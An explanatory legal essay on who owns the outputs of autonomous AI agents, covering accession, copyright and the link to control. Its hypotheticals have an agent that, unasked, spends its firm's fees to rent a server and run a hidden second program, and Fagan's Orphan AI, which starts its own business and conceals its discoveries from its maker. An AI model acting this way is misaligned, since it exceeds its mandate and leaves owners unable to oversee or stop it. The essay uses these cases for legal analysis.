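# Who owns what an autonomous AI agent produces, and why it matters for control

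## What an agent can produce and who might claim it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking many steps itself, such as writing code, buying supplies or sending messages, without a person approving each one. Firms use agents to write software, design products and deal with customers, and some agents earn money or start other programs. Property law, copyright, patent law, trade secrecy and contract each cover part of what an agent makes, and their rules can conflict over who owns it, partly because lawmakers wrote most of them with human makers in mind. Ownership also affects safety, because the person who stands to gain from an agent may have the most reason to supervise it.

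### How little direction an agent needs

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text and code. The model receives a request, works out a plan, calls on tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a payment service, and uses the results to choose its next step. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns an answer, an agent changes something outside the conversation. Regulators have not settled on one definition. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, compared the definitions European bodies use and found that all of them include autonomy, reasoning towards a goal, and the ability to act on an environment. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over long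 periods with little supervision. The distinction matters little for ownership, because a team of agents working for one firm raises much the same questions as a single agent.

The user, the person or firm that sets an agent to work, still supplies the goal. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, describe this as partial autonomy. A user might ask an agent to lower supply chain costs without adding vendors, and the agent decides how. The results vary from run to run. Two researchers who ask the same agent about climate policy could get one report built on econometric models and another on political feasibility, depending on which journals the agent found. Mukherjee and Chang add that an agent might use sources the user didn't specify, even against explicit guidance.

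In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a team of Claude agents rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents finished it in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code. A companion document, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, dates the run from August 7 to August 17. People wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

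People contributed almost nothing to the text but a good deal to the conditions under which the agents wrote it. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and the work succeeded only after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of the dependencies between theorems. The outcome under several of the ownership rules depends on which of these contributions counts.

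Agents do not always do this well on long tasks. OpenAI reported that its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, or running trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The Fermat project also had an unusual advantage, because a computer could check each step for the agents. Most businesses have no comparable way to check an agent's work.

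### The parts firm

To compare the rules, suppose a firm with twelve employees makes metal brackets and fittings. It rents an agent from a developer, which trains and supplies the AI model and runs the agent on its own servers. The firm's owner connects the agent to the company's files, machines and bank account and types a single instruction, "raise profits".

Over the next month the agent writes control software for the cutting machines, with settings that waste less steel. It designs a new bracket that carries the same load with less metal. It offers the software to other workshops for a monthly fee, which they pay into the firm's account. Then, without being asked, it starts a second program on a cloud server it rents with part of the fees. This program finds work for workshops with idle machines and collects a commission on each job. The firm's owner does not know the second program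 exists.

Law professor Frank Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical company, Parent, Inc., that builds a tool to look for gaps between existing patents. Parent tells the tool, Orphan AI, to generate profit. Orphan AI sets up its own business and sells medical diagnostic software based on discoveries that it never reported to Parent. Fagan concludes that Parent should own all of this. He considers building the tool the more fundamental contribution, and he argues that Parent would invest less in such tools if it could not keep what they produce.

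Parent, however, made, owns and uses its tool. The parts firm is only a user, which paid rent and typed two words, while the developer created the agent. When the agent is rented, Fagan's argument from creation therefore favours the developer, while the argument from investment could favour either party, depending on whose spending the law most needs to encourage.

### Six sorts of output

An output is anything an agent produces that someone could own. The law has no category for things made by AI agents, so each output falls under the rules that would apply if a person had made it.

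| Output | In the parts firm | Law that mainly governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical goods | Brackets cut from the firm's steel | Property law |
| Money and contract rights | Fees already paid, and the right to next month's | Contract and agency law |
| Texts and code | The control software and its manual | Copyright |
| Inventions | The bracket, if it is new and inventive enough | Patent law |
| Secrets | The cutting settings inside the software | Trade secrecy and contract |
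| Further programs | The commission-earning program | No settled rule |

Ownership of the brackets is the easiest to settle. The firm owned the steel, and the property doctrine of accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of the thing it is most closely connected with, also supports the firm's claim. The fees are nearly as simple. They belong to whoever is a party to the contracts with the other workshops, and an agent cannot be a party because it is not a legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that existing doctrines, including the rules on contracts made through electronic agents, already attribute an agent's conduct to an identifiable human principal.

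Code and inventions are harder to claim because their legal protection depends on who made them. Mukherjee and Chang note that the US Copyright Office refuses to register works that a machine produces without creative input from a human author. In the United States, only a natural person can be an inventor. The agent's control software and its bracket may therefore lack protection they would have received if an employee had made them. British copyright law is, on its face, more generous to the firm. A computer-generated work belongs to the person who made the necessary arrangements for its creation, according to the law firm CMS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

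A trade secret requires a holder who keeps it secret, but no author or inventor, which is why Orphan AI in Fagan's story keeps its diagnostic algorithm secret. One object can also fall into several rows of the table. The control software is a text, contains secret settings, and might embody an invention. The firm could have no copyright in the code and still have a remedy against someone who stole the settings.

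The second program is unusual because it produces outputs of its own. Its code is a text like any other, but the running program also signs up customers and takes commissions. Fagan reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that nobody owns an agent that another agent started without instructions. Fagan disagrees, arguing that assigning an owner to a productive thing generally does more good than leaving it without one. It can also be hard to tell which agent produced something. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like a single agent is often many running instances of several models. The paper is about harm, where the first step is to establish which AI caused it. Someone trying to trace the commissions to their source would face the same problem.

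### Who might claim them

Besides the developer and the user, the system owner may have a claim. The system owner is whoever owns the particular AI system, as distinct from the model inside it. For the parts firm, that is the developer, which runs the agent on its own servers and sells access. But if a software company had built a machining agent on the developer's model and rented it to the firm, the developer, the system owner and the user would be separate businesses, each with some argument for a share. The cloud company that hosts the second program is a fourth possible claimant, though a weak one. In Fagan's view, a large hosting provider has no special claim to a stray program on its servers, since it did nothing to attract the program and does not control it.

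If the firm instead downloads an open model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and runs it on a computer in the workshop, the firm is both user and system owner. The developer still wrote the licence but sees none of the work, and would struggle to learn that the bracket exists. In the Fermat project, Anthropic held all the roles, since it trained the model, set it to work and ran the system. But 106 of the files were adapted, with credit, from outsiders' earlier projects.

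Sometimes no owner can be found. The law may give no one an exclusive right to the bracket or the code, which leaves it in the public domain, where anybody may copy it. Or an owner may exist but be impossible to identify, which could happen with the second program if the firm closed and its records vanished.

The remaining possible claimant is the AI itself. CMS considered treating an autonomous system as a legal person, or as something like a child with a human guardian, but preferred to give ownership to whoever commissioned the work. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Tennessee did the same in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do so in Ohio. Newer bills of this kind would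 bar an AI system from owning property and from bearing responsibility for harm, according to AI Frontiers.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two models of accountability from Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. One ties every agent to a legally responsible human. The other makes the agent a legal person with its own assets, which it can use to pay court judgments. An agent that owned nothing could not pay, so under the second model an agent would own property mainly to compensate people it might injure.

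### Owning, answering and controlling

Who owns an agent's output and who is accountable for what the agent does are separate legal questions, and who controls the agent is a question of fact. In 2018, CMS called ownership and accountability inextricably linked, but acknowledged in the same note that giving ownership to the commissioner leaves open who is accountable for what the AI does.

Owning an output means having a right to use it, sell it or keep others from using it. Being liable for an agent's acts means owing compensation when they cause harm. Control is the practical ability to see what an agent does, stop it and correct it. If the new bracket snaps and injures a customer, the firm may well have to pay because it sold the bracket, whether or not anyone holds a patent on the design. The developer can switch off the rented agent immediately, even though it may have no right to any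 of the fees. The firm may own the second program and owe money for what it does, yet be unable to stop it.

Fagan accepts this last combination. Once Orphan AI has set up its own business, Parent's chain of control is broken, perhaps in a way that careful programming could not have prevented. Fagan thinks the law could still hold Parent strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Legislators can also write the separation into a definition, as in a Missouri House of Representatives bill that defines an "end-user" as someone who relies on an AI system for particular tasks and does not have control over it. That definition only partly fits the owner of the parts firm. She cannot see inside the agent or change how it reasons, but she can cancel the subscription, cut off the bank account and read the logs.

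Shruti Rajagopalan observes, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that agents act in the world without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human responsible for them. By contrast, companies, temples and other nonhuman legal persons have always worked through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace.

The idea linking ownership to control is that whoever takes the gains from an agent has a reason to watch it. If the parts firm keeps the fees and the profit on the bracket, a botched design or an angry customer reduces its earnings, so checking the agent's work is worth the time. Fagan relies on a version of this idea in arguing that clear ownership encourages people to look after and improve what they have. The incentive could fail if the gains arrive whether or not anyone checks, if the harm falls on strangers, or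 if the owner lacks the skill to spot a fault. *The Agent Economy* (2026) instead traces tight control to liability. It predicts that a sponsor who bears full responsibility for an agent will control it tightly, and counts that as a drawback because it limits what the agent can do. If the parts firm keeps the fees but the courts make the developer pay for the broken bracket, the firm could be the one with reason to watch the agent under the first account, and the developer under the second.

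## How the owner of a thing comes to own what it yields

A firm that claims everything its agent produces, including a program nobody at the firm has heard of, needs a rule that gives it title without requiring effort or knowledge. Accession is such a rule. Under it, the owner of a cow owns the calf from birth, even if she has never seen it, and doesn't have to show that she deserves it.

### Finding the closest connection

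Writers on property usually start with first possession, under which an unowned thing goes to whoever takes control of it first. The Columbia law professor Thomas Merrill, in *Accession and Original Ownership* (2009), described accession as a second and less studied way for a thing to get its first owner. A court that applies accession identifies the new thing, finds the already owned thing with the most prominent connection to it, and awards the whole of the new thing to that thing's owner. Unlike a first possessor, this owner does not have to reach the new thing before others or do anything else to acquire it.

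Fagan collects the standard examples, most of them from Merrill. The young of a domestic animal belong to the owner of the mother unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Crops belong to the owner of the soil, whether they grow back every year or need planting. Land that a river builds up gradually goes to the owner of the bank. A fixture, an object with a close physical tie to land, such as a building, goes to the landowner. Interest on escrow money or a security deposit goes to the owner of the principal if no contract covers it. The same reasoning applies to increases in value, so the owner of a tank of oil keeps the gain when the price jumps.

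Some of these rules are very old, and the Roman versions had qualifications that are still useful. Under *The Institutes of Justinian*, a sixth-century textbook translated by Moyle (1913), soil that a river adds to a field too slowly to notice belongs to the field's owner. If a flood tears off a piece of land and carries it downstream, the original owner keeps it until it has grown firmly into the neighbour's ground. A house belongs to the owner of the land under it, even if somebody else built it. But a builder who possessed the land and honestly thought it was his could refuse to give up the house until the landowner paid for the materials and labour.

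It is less obvious what makes one connection more prominent than another. Fagan attributes it to social norms, while the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, attributed it to imagination. Hume thought the mind treats a small thing as belonging with the large thing it is attached to, but not the reverse. In his example, rule over Great Britain seems to bring with it rule over the Orkneys and the Isle of Man, but a claim to the Orkneys does not seem to bring with it a claim to Great Britain.

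### When two people supplied the parts

Accession becomes harder to apply when two people have each contributed something to the new thing. Roman jurists used three doctrines for these cases.

| Doctrine | What happens | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|
| *Accessio* | Someone weaves one person's purple thread into another's cloth | The owner of the principal part, here the cloth |
| *Specificatio* | One person's labour turns another's grapes into wine | The maker, unless the thing could go back to its raw material, as a gold cup can |
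| *Confusio* | Two people's wine runs together in one vat | Both, in proportion to what each put in |

The principal part did not have to be the more valuable one. The Roman jurists gave purple thread woven into cloth to the cloth's owner, even if the thread was worth more, and they gave a poem written in gold letters to the owner of the paper. But they gave a painted board to the painter, because they thought it absurd for a masterpiece to go to the owner of a worthless piece of wood.

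Hume thought these decisions disagreed with one another, and he listed the considerations behind the disagreement. One part of a compound thing may count as the principal part because it lasts longer, is worth more, is easier to notice, is larger, or has an existence that is "more separate and independent". These considerations can conflict, and Hume thought that in some cases they balance so evenly that reasoning can't settle the matter and legislators have to choose.

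Modern law has also not settled who owns a new thing made from someone else's materials. According to nearly all textbooks on English law, a newly manufactured thing belongs to its maker, but Waghorn, in *Specificatio's Raw Materials*, examines the cases they rely on and argues that English law has no clear rule. Lawyers disagree about when a thing counts as new. Different lawyers ask whether someone has transformed it, whether it has gained value, whether its chemistry has changed, or whether it could return to its earlier state.

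American courts have been more willing to give the thing to the maker, within limits. In *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), the Michigan judge Cooley considered who owned hoops that Wetherbee had made from timber on other people's land, under a licence from a man who had already sold his share of the land. According to Lexplug's summary of a related case, *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin*, $25 worth of trees had become $700 worth of hoops, and an honest improver who changes a thing that much may gain title to it. *The Accession Insight and Patent Infringement Remedies* points out that he must still pay the original owner for the materials. In *Isle Royale*, Cooley refused any payment to someone who had worked on another's trees by mistake, because the work had changed them too little for the doctrine to apply.

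### Why a single owner is worth having

Merrill's case for accession is mainly economic. Anyone can see which cow a calf came from, so settling who owns it takes little effort, and the calf has only one owner. That owner takes both the gains and the losses from how she manages her property. A farmer gets a healthy calf if she feeds her cow well and may lose both animals if she neglects it.

Fagan adds that when title is doubtful, people avoid buying the property, cannot easily borrow against it, and tend to neglect or overuse it. If selling things cost nothing, the choice of first owner would hardly matter, since each thing would end up with whoever could use it best. Because sales do cost something, it helps to award ownership quickly and with certainty. Accession also avoids a race for first possession, in which everyone who arrives too late has wasted their effort.

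Merrill makes this claim for places where property rights are extensive and well enforced, and he has doubts on grounds other than efficiency. Herstein (2010), in *Principles of First Title*, summarises these doubts as that accession rewards status and luck over desert and makes people who already own things richer. Herstein also warns about switching to accession from another rule. Karl Marx wrote about a nineteenth-century reform that gave fallen branches to the owner of the trees, ending a long-standing custom of letting peasants gather them. Herstein reports that five-sixths of all criminal prosecutions in Prussia came to concern wood "theft". Something similar, though far less harsh, could happen if courts read accession as giving developers whatever their models produce, because a few companies would then have a claim on the work of all their customers.

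### Parent, Inc. and Orphan AI

Fagan's story of Parent, Inc. applies accession to a program that has separated from its maker. Orphan AI originally drafted inventions to fill gaps between patents, and marketed licences to the businesses that owned the patents on either side of each gap. It later set up a separate company for itself, Orphan, Inc.

Fagan acknowledges that Orphan, Inc. probably could not exist today. American corporations need human directors, and a limited liability company with no members usually has only 90 days before it may have to dissolve. He assumes the law has changed so that he can ask who would own the company. Orphan, Inc. is using Parent's intellectual property, and Parent could recover the value of that use without relying on accession.

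Fagan reviews the accession rules and finds that most fit spawned programs badly. A newborn calf needs its mother, whereas Orphan AI does not need Parent. Crops, fixtures and river soil stay close to the land they belong with, but a program can run anywhere, indefinitely. Adapted books and improved inventions resemble the originals, but a spawned program may have nothing in common with the program that wrote it.

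That leaves mixed goods, where two people supplied the parts. Fagan treats Orphan AI's searching and marketing as labour and Parent's building of Orphan AI as the other input. He accepts that Orphan AI may have done more of the work but ranks Parent's input higher, because Orphan AI could have done nothing without it.

Fagan notes that Hume's last test could lead to the opposite answer. Orphan AI now exists separately and independently, so it might count as the principal part, and its output would then belong to it rather than to Parent. Fagan chooses between them by asking which award would do society more good. Parent and Orphan AI would run the same code and sell through the same channels, so neither would make better use of the discoveries. He favors Parent because it needs a reason to invest.

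Fagan rejects splitting the output for the same reason. Dividing it between Parent and Orphan, Inc. only changes who gets which share of a fixed amount, while the prospect of owning everything leads Parent to invest more, which increases the output. A partial share might be enough to get Orphan AI built, but he thinks society gains more from full investment than from any division.

His conclusion is sounder than the analogy that leads to it. The mixed-goods rules settle disputes between two owners, but Orphan AI owns nothing. It is Parent's property, so its labour is also Parent's input, and there is no second owner whose contribution must be weighed against Parent's. Contributions do need weighing when one firm made the tool and another used it, but the analogy is then much less helpful for choosing a single owner, because *confusio* made the contributors co-owners.

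The investment argument also has a gap. In discussing lost programs, Fagan argues that an accidental loss does not discourage anyone from building a program, since the builder never expected the loss. By the same logic, if Parent never expected Orphan AI to start a business, losing that business would not have made Parent build less. The investment argument applies fully only once developers and users expect their agents to start profitable ventures unasked. That is reasonable to expect of an agent given an instruction as broad as "raise profits".

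### Cowen's ownerless programs

Tyler Cowen argued the contrary in a 2023 newspaper column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *At what rate should we tax AI workers?* (2023). He wrote that because agents can create further agents, governments will not be able to assign all the income from AI to human or corporate owners, "as in many cases there won't be any".

The column does not give a legal argument for that. Cowen's subject is tax, and he treats ownerless agents as a fact that tax authorities will have to deal with. They could let such agents work tax-free, like honeybees, but then people would have a reason to program an agent to serve them, renounce ownership of it and enjoy its services untaxed. He adds that this problem gets worse as people get better at making agents do what they want. In his scenario a person gives up only the title to an agent and keeps much of the control over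 it.

Accession gives little support to the idea, which Fagan attributes to Cowen, that a program has no owner if nobody gave an instruction to create it. Nobody instructs a cow to have a calf or a river to deposit soil, and ownership doesn't depend on the owner's intentions in either case. Fagan's main reply is that every chain of programs starts with a person. If a corporation writes an algorithm in 2025 and that algorithm creates another a hundred years later, he would give the second one to the corporation, provided the corporation still exists.

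Hume would have been less sure. He thought a relation could pass from one object to the next but weakened with each step, "till the thought loses the chain by too long a progress". Pearson similarly argues in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that a chain of agents can grow so long that nobody can meaningfully connect the last one to the first one's creator, and that somebody else may have retrained the original model or merged it with another. Fagan has the better argument for short chains like the parts firm's, where the second program is only one step from the agent that started it. Part of the trouble with long chains is proving the connection, and agents that nobody can trace to a person need a different rule.

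### Which firm is the parent?

For a rented agent, "the owner of the mother" could mean the developer, the system owner or the user.

Roman law dealt with a similar arrangement through the usufruct, a right to use another person's property and take its fruits without owning it. The holder of a usufruct over a flock owned its lambs and kids from birth. In return, the holder had to replace animals that died with young from the flock and look after the property as a careful head of a family would. A tenant farmer was in much the same position, except that he owned the crops only once he gathered them. Under a similar rule, the parts firm would own what the agent yields during the subscription, and the developer would still own the model.

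Another Roman rule gives a reason for that result. A man who bought land in good faith from someone who turned out not to own it could keep the crops he had gathered and used, in return for his "care and cultivation". The person who tended the source owned the yield. The parts firm chose the goal, connected the agent to its machines and can check the results, so it has tended this use of the agent more than anyone else. But the developer has tended the model, and a developer that constantly updates and supervises its agents could make the same argument.

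*A Common Law Theory of Ownership for AI-Created Properties*, by Padmanabhan and Wadsworth, also uses accession, along with the rules for capturing wild animals, to give rights to both the users and the owners of AI systems. This does not resolve a dispute between a user and an owner who both want the same output.

The answer may vary with the output. The cutting software is closely connected to the firm because it runs the firm's machines and saves its steel. But suppose a man with no business typed "make money" into the same agent and it wrote a popular puzzle game. Little besides his subscription and prompt would connect him to the game, so the developer's claim by accession would look stronger. The usufruct rule would still favour him, because it does not depend on how much he did.

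### When the output looks nothing like its source

Accession usually depends on some visible link, such as birth, contact or resemblance. Without one, the only connection is that one thing caused another to exist, and causation alone is too broad a basis for ownership. A toolmaker, for example, does not own the houses that builders put up with her hammers. *Wetherbee v. Green* shows that a great enough change can even take a thing away from the owner of the material it was made from. In disputes over agents, the case would help a user who had turned a developer's raw material into something far more valuable. It would help the user less if the developer's agent had done all the transforming.

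We also can't predict from a resource's value whether the law will apply accession to it. Fagan describes two cases in which the law moved towards accession as a resource became more valuable. Internet domain names at first went to whoever registered them, but after speculators began buying up famous brand names, courts and Congress sided with the trademark owners. Crowded streets often go from first-come parking to permits for residents. River water follows the opposite pattern. According to *Accession, Riparianism, and the Colorado Doctrine*, American law treats it as an accessory to the land beside it in the wet east, where it is worth little, and as a separate object of property in the arid west. If programs started by other programs become very valuable, courts could treat them either as accessories to the programs that started them or as separate property.

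In the DABUS cases, courts refused to let Stephen Thaler use accession to claim rights in inventions he said were made by DABUS, an AI system he owned.

### A chain of several firms

Fagan's argument for giving everything to one party assumes that only one party invests. If the parts firm rented its agent from a software company that had built on the developer's model, all three would have spent money on the new bracket. Giving the whole output to the developer would discourage the other two from investing, which is the problem Fagan tries to avoid by giving everything to Parent.

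Prices can largely compensate firms that contribute to the output but don't own it. If the parts firm gets the output, the developer and the software company can charge more for their products. The firms can also agree on a different ownership arrangement. As Waghorn explains, a leather supplier may sell on terms that make the supplier the owner of the clothes made from it until the buyer has paid. A default rule that gives everything to one firm therefore does little damage when the firms already deal with each other.

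An all-or-nothing award does more damage among strangers. Suppose the second program had, by an honest mistake, used scheduling software that belonged to somebody the parts firm had never dealt with. *Accession, Property Acquisition, and Libertarianism* (Dominiak, 2024) describes a version of accession for people who have no contract and act in good faith. If A dyes B's wool, mistaking it for his own, B owns the dyed wool because the wool is the more prominent part, but B must pay A for the dye and the labour. The wool still has one owner who can use or sell it, and A does not lose out. This seems a better rule for agents than an all-or-nothing award, at least while there are few contributors. With dozens, the cost of working out what each is owed could use up the savings that make accession attractive.

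Such mixed solutions are common for new resources. Lifshitz (2016) studied rights in wind energy in *Rethinking original ownership* and argued that the law often combines accession with first possession.

### The fees and the second program

The contracts behind the monthly fees from other workshops already give those fees to the firm, so accession is hardly needed there. It matters for what the fees earn. If the agent put spare fees in a savings account, the interest would go to the firm, as owner of the principal. The agent could not own any of this money because, as Pearson notes, AI agents cannot legally hold assets.

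The second program's code came from the developer's agent, and the program may depend on the developer's model for every decision. But the fees pay for its server, and its purpose came from the firm's instruction. The program belongs to the firm if it is like a lamb born to a rented flock or like interest on the firm's money. Only a comparison of the value of each side's input could favour the developer, and the developer has already charged rent for its input.

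Payment is also the easiest connection to prove. A bank record shows who paid for the server, whereas an argument about whether the model or the instruction mattered more could go on for years. Once the program's commissions cover the server rent, it no longer needs that person's money, but this should not change who owns what it earns. Interest earned on interest likewise belongs to the owner of the original deposit.

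The firm that owns the program takes its losses as well as its earnings, so if the commissions stop, the firm pays the remaining server rent. Accession makes the firm's owner responsible for a program she does not know about, and ownership gives her no incentive to look after it until she knows she has it. She would most likely learn of it from the server charge on the firm's bank statement.

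## Copyright in work with no human author: employer ownership and the British rule

Accession can give the parts firm its brackets and its fees, but not copyright in the control software. The right to stop other people copying the code is separate from ownership of the computer that holds it, and exists only by statute. Copyright statutes generally give the right to an author, so a firm that wants to control copies of its agent's work has to name one. In the United States an employer counts as the author of what its employees write, and several legal scholars have proposed extending that rule to AI systems. A federal appeals court refused to do so in 2025. Since 1988 Britain has had a rule for works with no human author, though its government now proposes to repeal it.

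### When an employer counts as the author

Under the US Copyright Act, copyright belongs to a work's author from the moment of creation. The author is normally the person who turned an idea into fixed words, images or code. The main exception is work made for hire, where the employer or other hiring party is "considered the author" of what someone else made under section 201(b). The hiring party then owns the copyright unless the two have agreed otherwise in a signed document.

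Section 101 allows this result when an employee prepares the work within the scope of the job, or in some cases when someone commissions it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*, a commissioned work qualifies only if it is one of nine kinds: contributions to collective works such as magazines, parts of films, translations, supplementary works such as forewords, compilations, instructional texts, tests, answers to tests, and atlases. All parties must also sign a document that expressly calls the commissioned work one made for hire. Software isn't on the list, so a firm that hires a freelance programmer usually needs her to transfer the copyright in writing.

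The U.S. Supreme Court settled who counts as an employee under copyright law in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). A Washington charity had asked the sculptor James Earl Reid to make a statue of a homeless family for a Christmas pageant. Its members chose the theme and the title, steered Reid towards figures lying on a steam grate, and insisted on a shopping cart instead of the suitcases or shopping bags he wanted. The two sides didn't discuss copyright until they fell out, when each tried to register it. The trial judge gave it to the charity because it had been the motivating force behind the statue.

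The Supreme Court rejected any test based on the hiring party's control over the product, whether actual control or only the right to it. Anyone who commissions a work can specify what she wants, so such a test would make most commissions works for hire and leave little point to Congress's list of nine eligible categories. The parties also need to know at the outset who will own the result. The Court instead applied agency law, the rules on one person acting for another, and considered the hiring party's right to control "the manner and means" of production. Other factors include who supplies the tools, where the work happens, how long the relationship lasts, whether the hirer can assign further projects, who sets the hours, who hires assistants, and how the hirer handles pay, benefits and tax. No single factor is decisive. Reid had his own studio, tools, hours and assistants, and he worked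 for the charity for less than two months. He was therefore an independent contractor and the statue was not made for hire, although the charity might still have been a joint author.

The doctrine therefore favours the party that directs the work, but only if it can direct how the work is done. Choosing the result is not enough outside an employment relationship. Publishers and authors settled on the first categories in the list of nine for a similar reason: such works are usually made at the "instance, direction, and risk" of a publisher or producer.

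The parts firm's agent looks rather like Reid by these factors. The firm named a result, higher profits, and left the manner and means to the agent. The agent works on the developer's servers with the developer's tools, and it took on an assistant of sorts when it started the second program. Two factors favor employee status: the firm can give the agent any task at any hour, and the software serves the firm's regular business. Benefits and payroll taxes have no equivalent for an agent. If anyone controls the manner and means, it is mostly the developer, which trained the agent and limits what it can do.

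### Treating the machine as an employee

People tried to register machine-made works long before chatbots existed. Bridy (2016) recounts in *The Evolution of Authorship* how two mathematicians programmed a Datatron computer in 1956 to compose popular songs. It could compose four thousand an hour. The Copyright Office refused to register one of them, "Push Button Bertha", because nobody had ever tried to register music written by a machine.

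Bridy, a law professor, also discusses AARON, a painting program that the artist Harold Cohen refined over thirty years. Cohen wrote the code, but he didn't make the paintings and couldn't predict exactly how they would look. Bridy thinks it would be a mistake to call him their author in fact, and unworkable to give legal rights to the program. The work-made-for-hire doctrine avoids both problems because it already lets a company be the legal author of something it did not write. She suggests that Congress could add works prepared autonomously by computers to the definition of work made for hire in section 101, but acknowledges that there may be policy reasons not to create more copyrights this way.

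Bridy focused on who should own the copyright and said little about who should answer for what the program does. Yanisky-Ravid (2017), in *Generating Rembrandt*, addresses both. She describes AI systems as unpredictable and able to choose among alternatives, and would treat them as employees or contractors of the people and firms that use them, so that whoever benefits from a system is also responsible for it. Jung (2020), in *Do Androids Dream of Copyright?*, thinks the popular ownership proposals deal incompletely with liability and incentives, and proposes calling the AI the author in fact and the programmer the author in law.

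The parts firm would own its software under Yanisky-Ravid's proposal, which treats the user as the employer, and the developer would own it under Jung's, which treats the programmer as the employer. The comparison with employment doesn't settle which of them is the employer, because there is no employment contract that names one.

The hope for accountability has a basis in agency law. Courts use "scope of employment" to decide both which works an employer owns and when an employer must pay for harm an employee does. But an amendment to the Copyright Act would carry over only the ownership rule. Copyright also arises without registration, so a program could have an owner whom no public record names. American owners generally have to register before they can sue a copier, which gives them a reason to come forward when they want to collect money but not when their program has damaged something.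 An accountability rule would need to require registration of the agent or program itself, whether or not its owner wanted to sue anyone.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the employee theory in court. On May 19, 2019, he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as the author and himself as the copyright claimant. He described the work as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine".

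The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human had made it. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, and both times he agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. He argued that requiring a human author was unconstitutional and had no support in the statute or the cases. He also argued that companies, which are not human, can already be authors of work made for hire. The Office's Review Board replied that Thaler and the machine had no contract.

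Thaler then sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. The federal district court ruled against him in 2023, calling human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright". It held that the work-for-hire rule gives an employer copyright only in work that qualifies for it. The picture never qualified, so Thaler had no copyright to claim even if he was the machine's employer. Thaler also argued, for the first time, that he had instructed and directed the machine. The judge held that he had waived this argument because he had described the picture in his application as the work of a machine acting alone.

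Thaler appealed and lost again in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 18, 2025). The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the court, looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. Authors own their copyrights at once, so they must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. A transfer of copyright needs the owner's signature, and a dead author's spouse, children or grandchildren can take over the power to end it. Other provisions refer to an author's nationality or domicile, and to the intention of joint authors to merge their contributions. Machines have none of these attributes, and wherever the Act mentions machines it treats them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

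Millett's argument depends on all these provisions together, and on the Copyright Office having formally required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the present Act. She did not make any single provision a test of authorship. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote books that qualified for copyright even when the law forbade them to own it.

Companies are an obvious difficulty for this argument, since they have no spouses or children either. Millett reasoned for the court that because an employer is only "considered" the author, authorship begins with a human maker and passes to the employer instantly by operation of law. Bridy had read the same provision differently. She thought Congress could have written a transfer from employee to employer, but chose to treat the employer as the author from the start. Her reading fits the provision at least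 as well. The court's second ground doesn't depend on the word "considered". The Act protects only "original works of authorship", and that requirement also covers work made for hire, so a human being must make the work before any employer can be considered its author. Congress could still adopt Bridy's proposal, but after this ruling an amendment would have to state plainly that no human author is necessary.

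Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage people from building and running creative machines. The court replied that the Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives, and that people can still own what they make with AI's help. This is a good answer for a designer who uses AI as a tool, but a weaker one for the parts firm's owner, who wanted to start an agent and leave it alone.

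No court decided whether making and using the machine made Thaler himself the author. The appeals court held that he had forfeited that argument because his opening brief spent only one sentence on the earlier finding that he had waived it. The court also left open whether the Constitution requires a human author. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The government had told the justices that the case concerned only whether a machine can be an author, not the broader question of works that people create using AI. The refusal doesn't bind other courts to the D.C. Circuit's view, though the Seventh Circuit had already held that authors must be human.

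The undecided argument is the important one for anyone who sets an agent to work, and its success would depend on how much that person contributed.

### Britain's "arrangements necessary"

British law protects literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates with no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the legal author is the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The rule covers software because the Act counts a program as a literary work. Protection lasts for 50 years from creation, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lord Young, the minister who introduced the rule, described it as the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, and he wanted people to invest in AI with confidence.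 The government of the day also had weather maps and statistical data in mind. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules.

In effect, the British rule is closer to accession than to ordinary copyright. The arranger owns the copyright because of a connection with the process, and does not have to write or even read the result.

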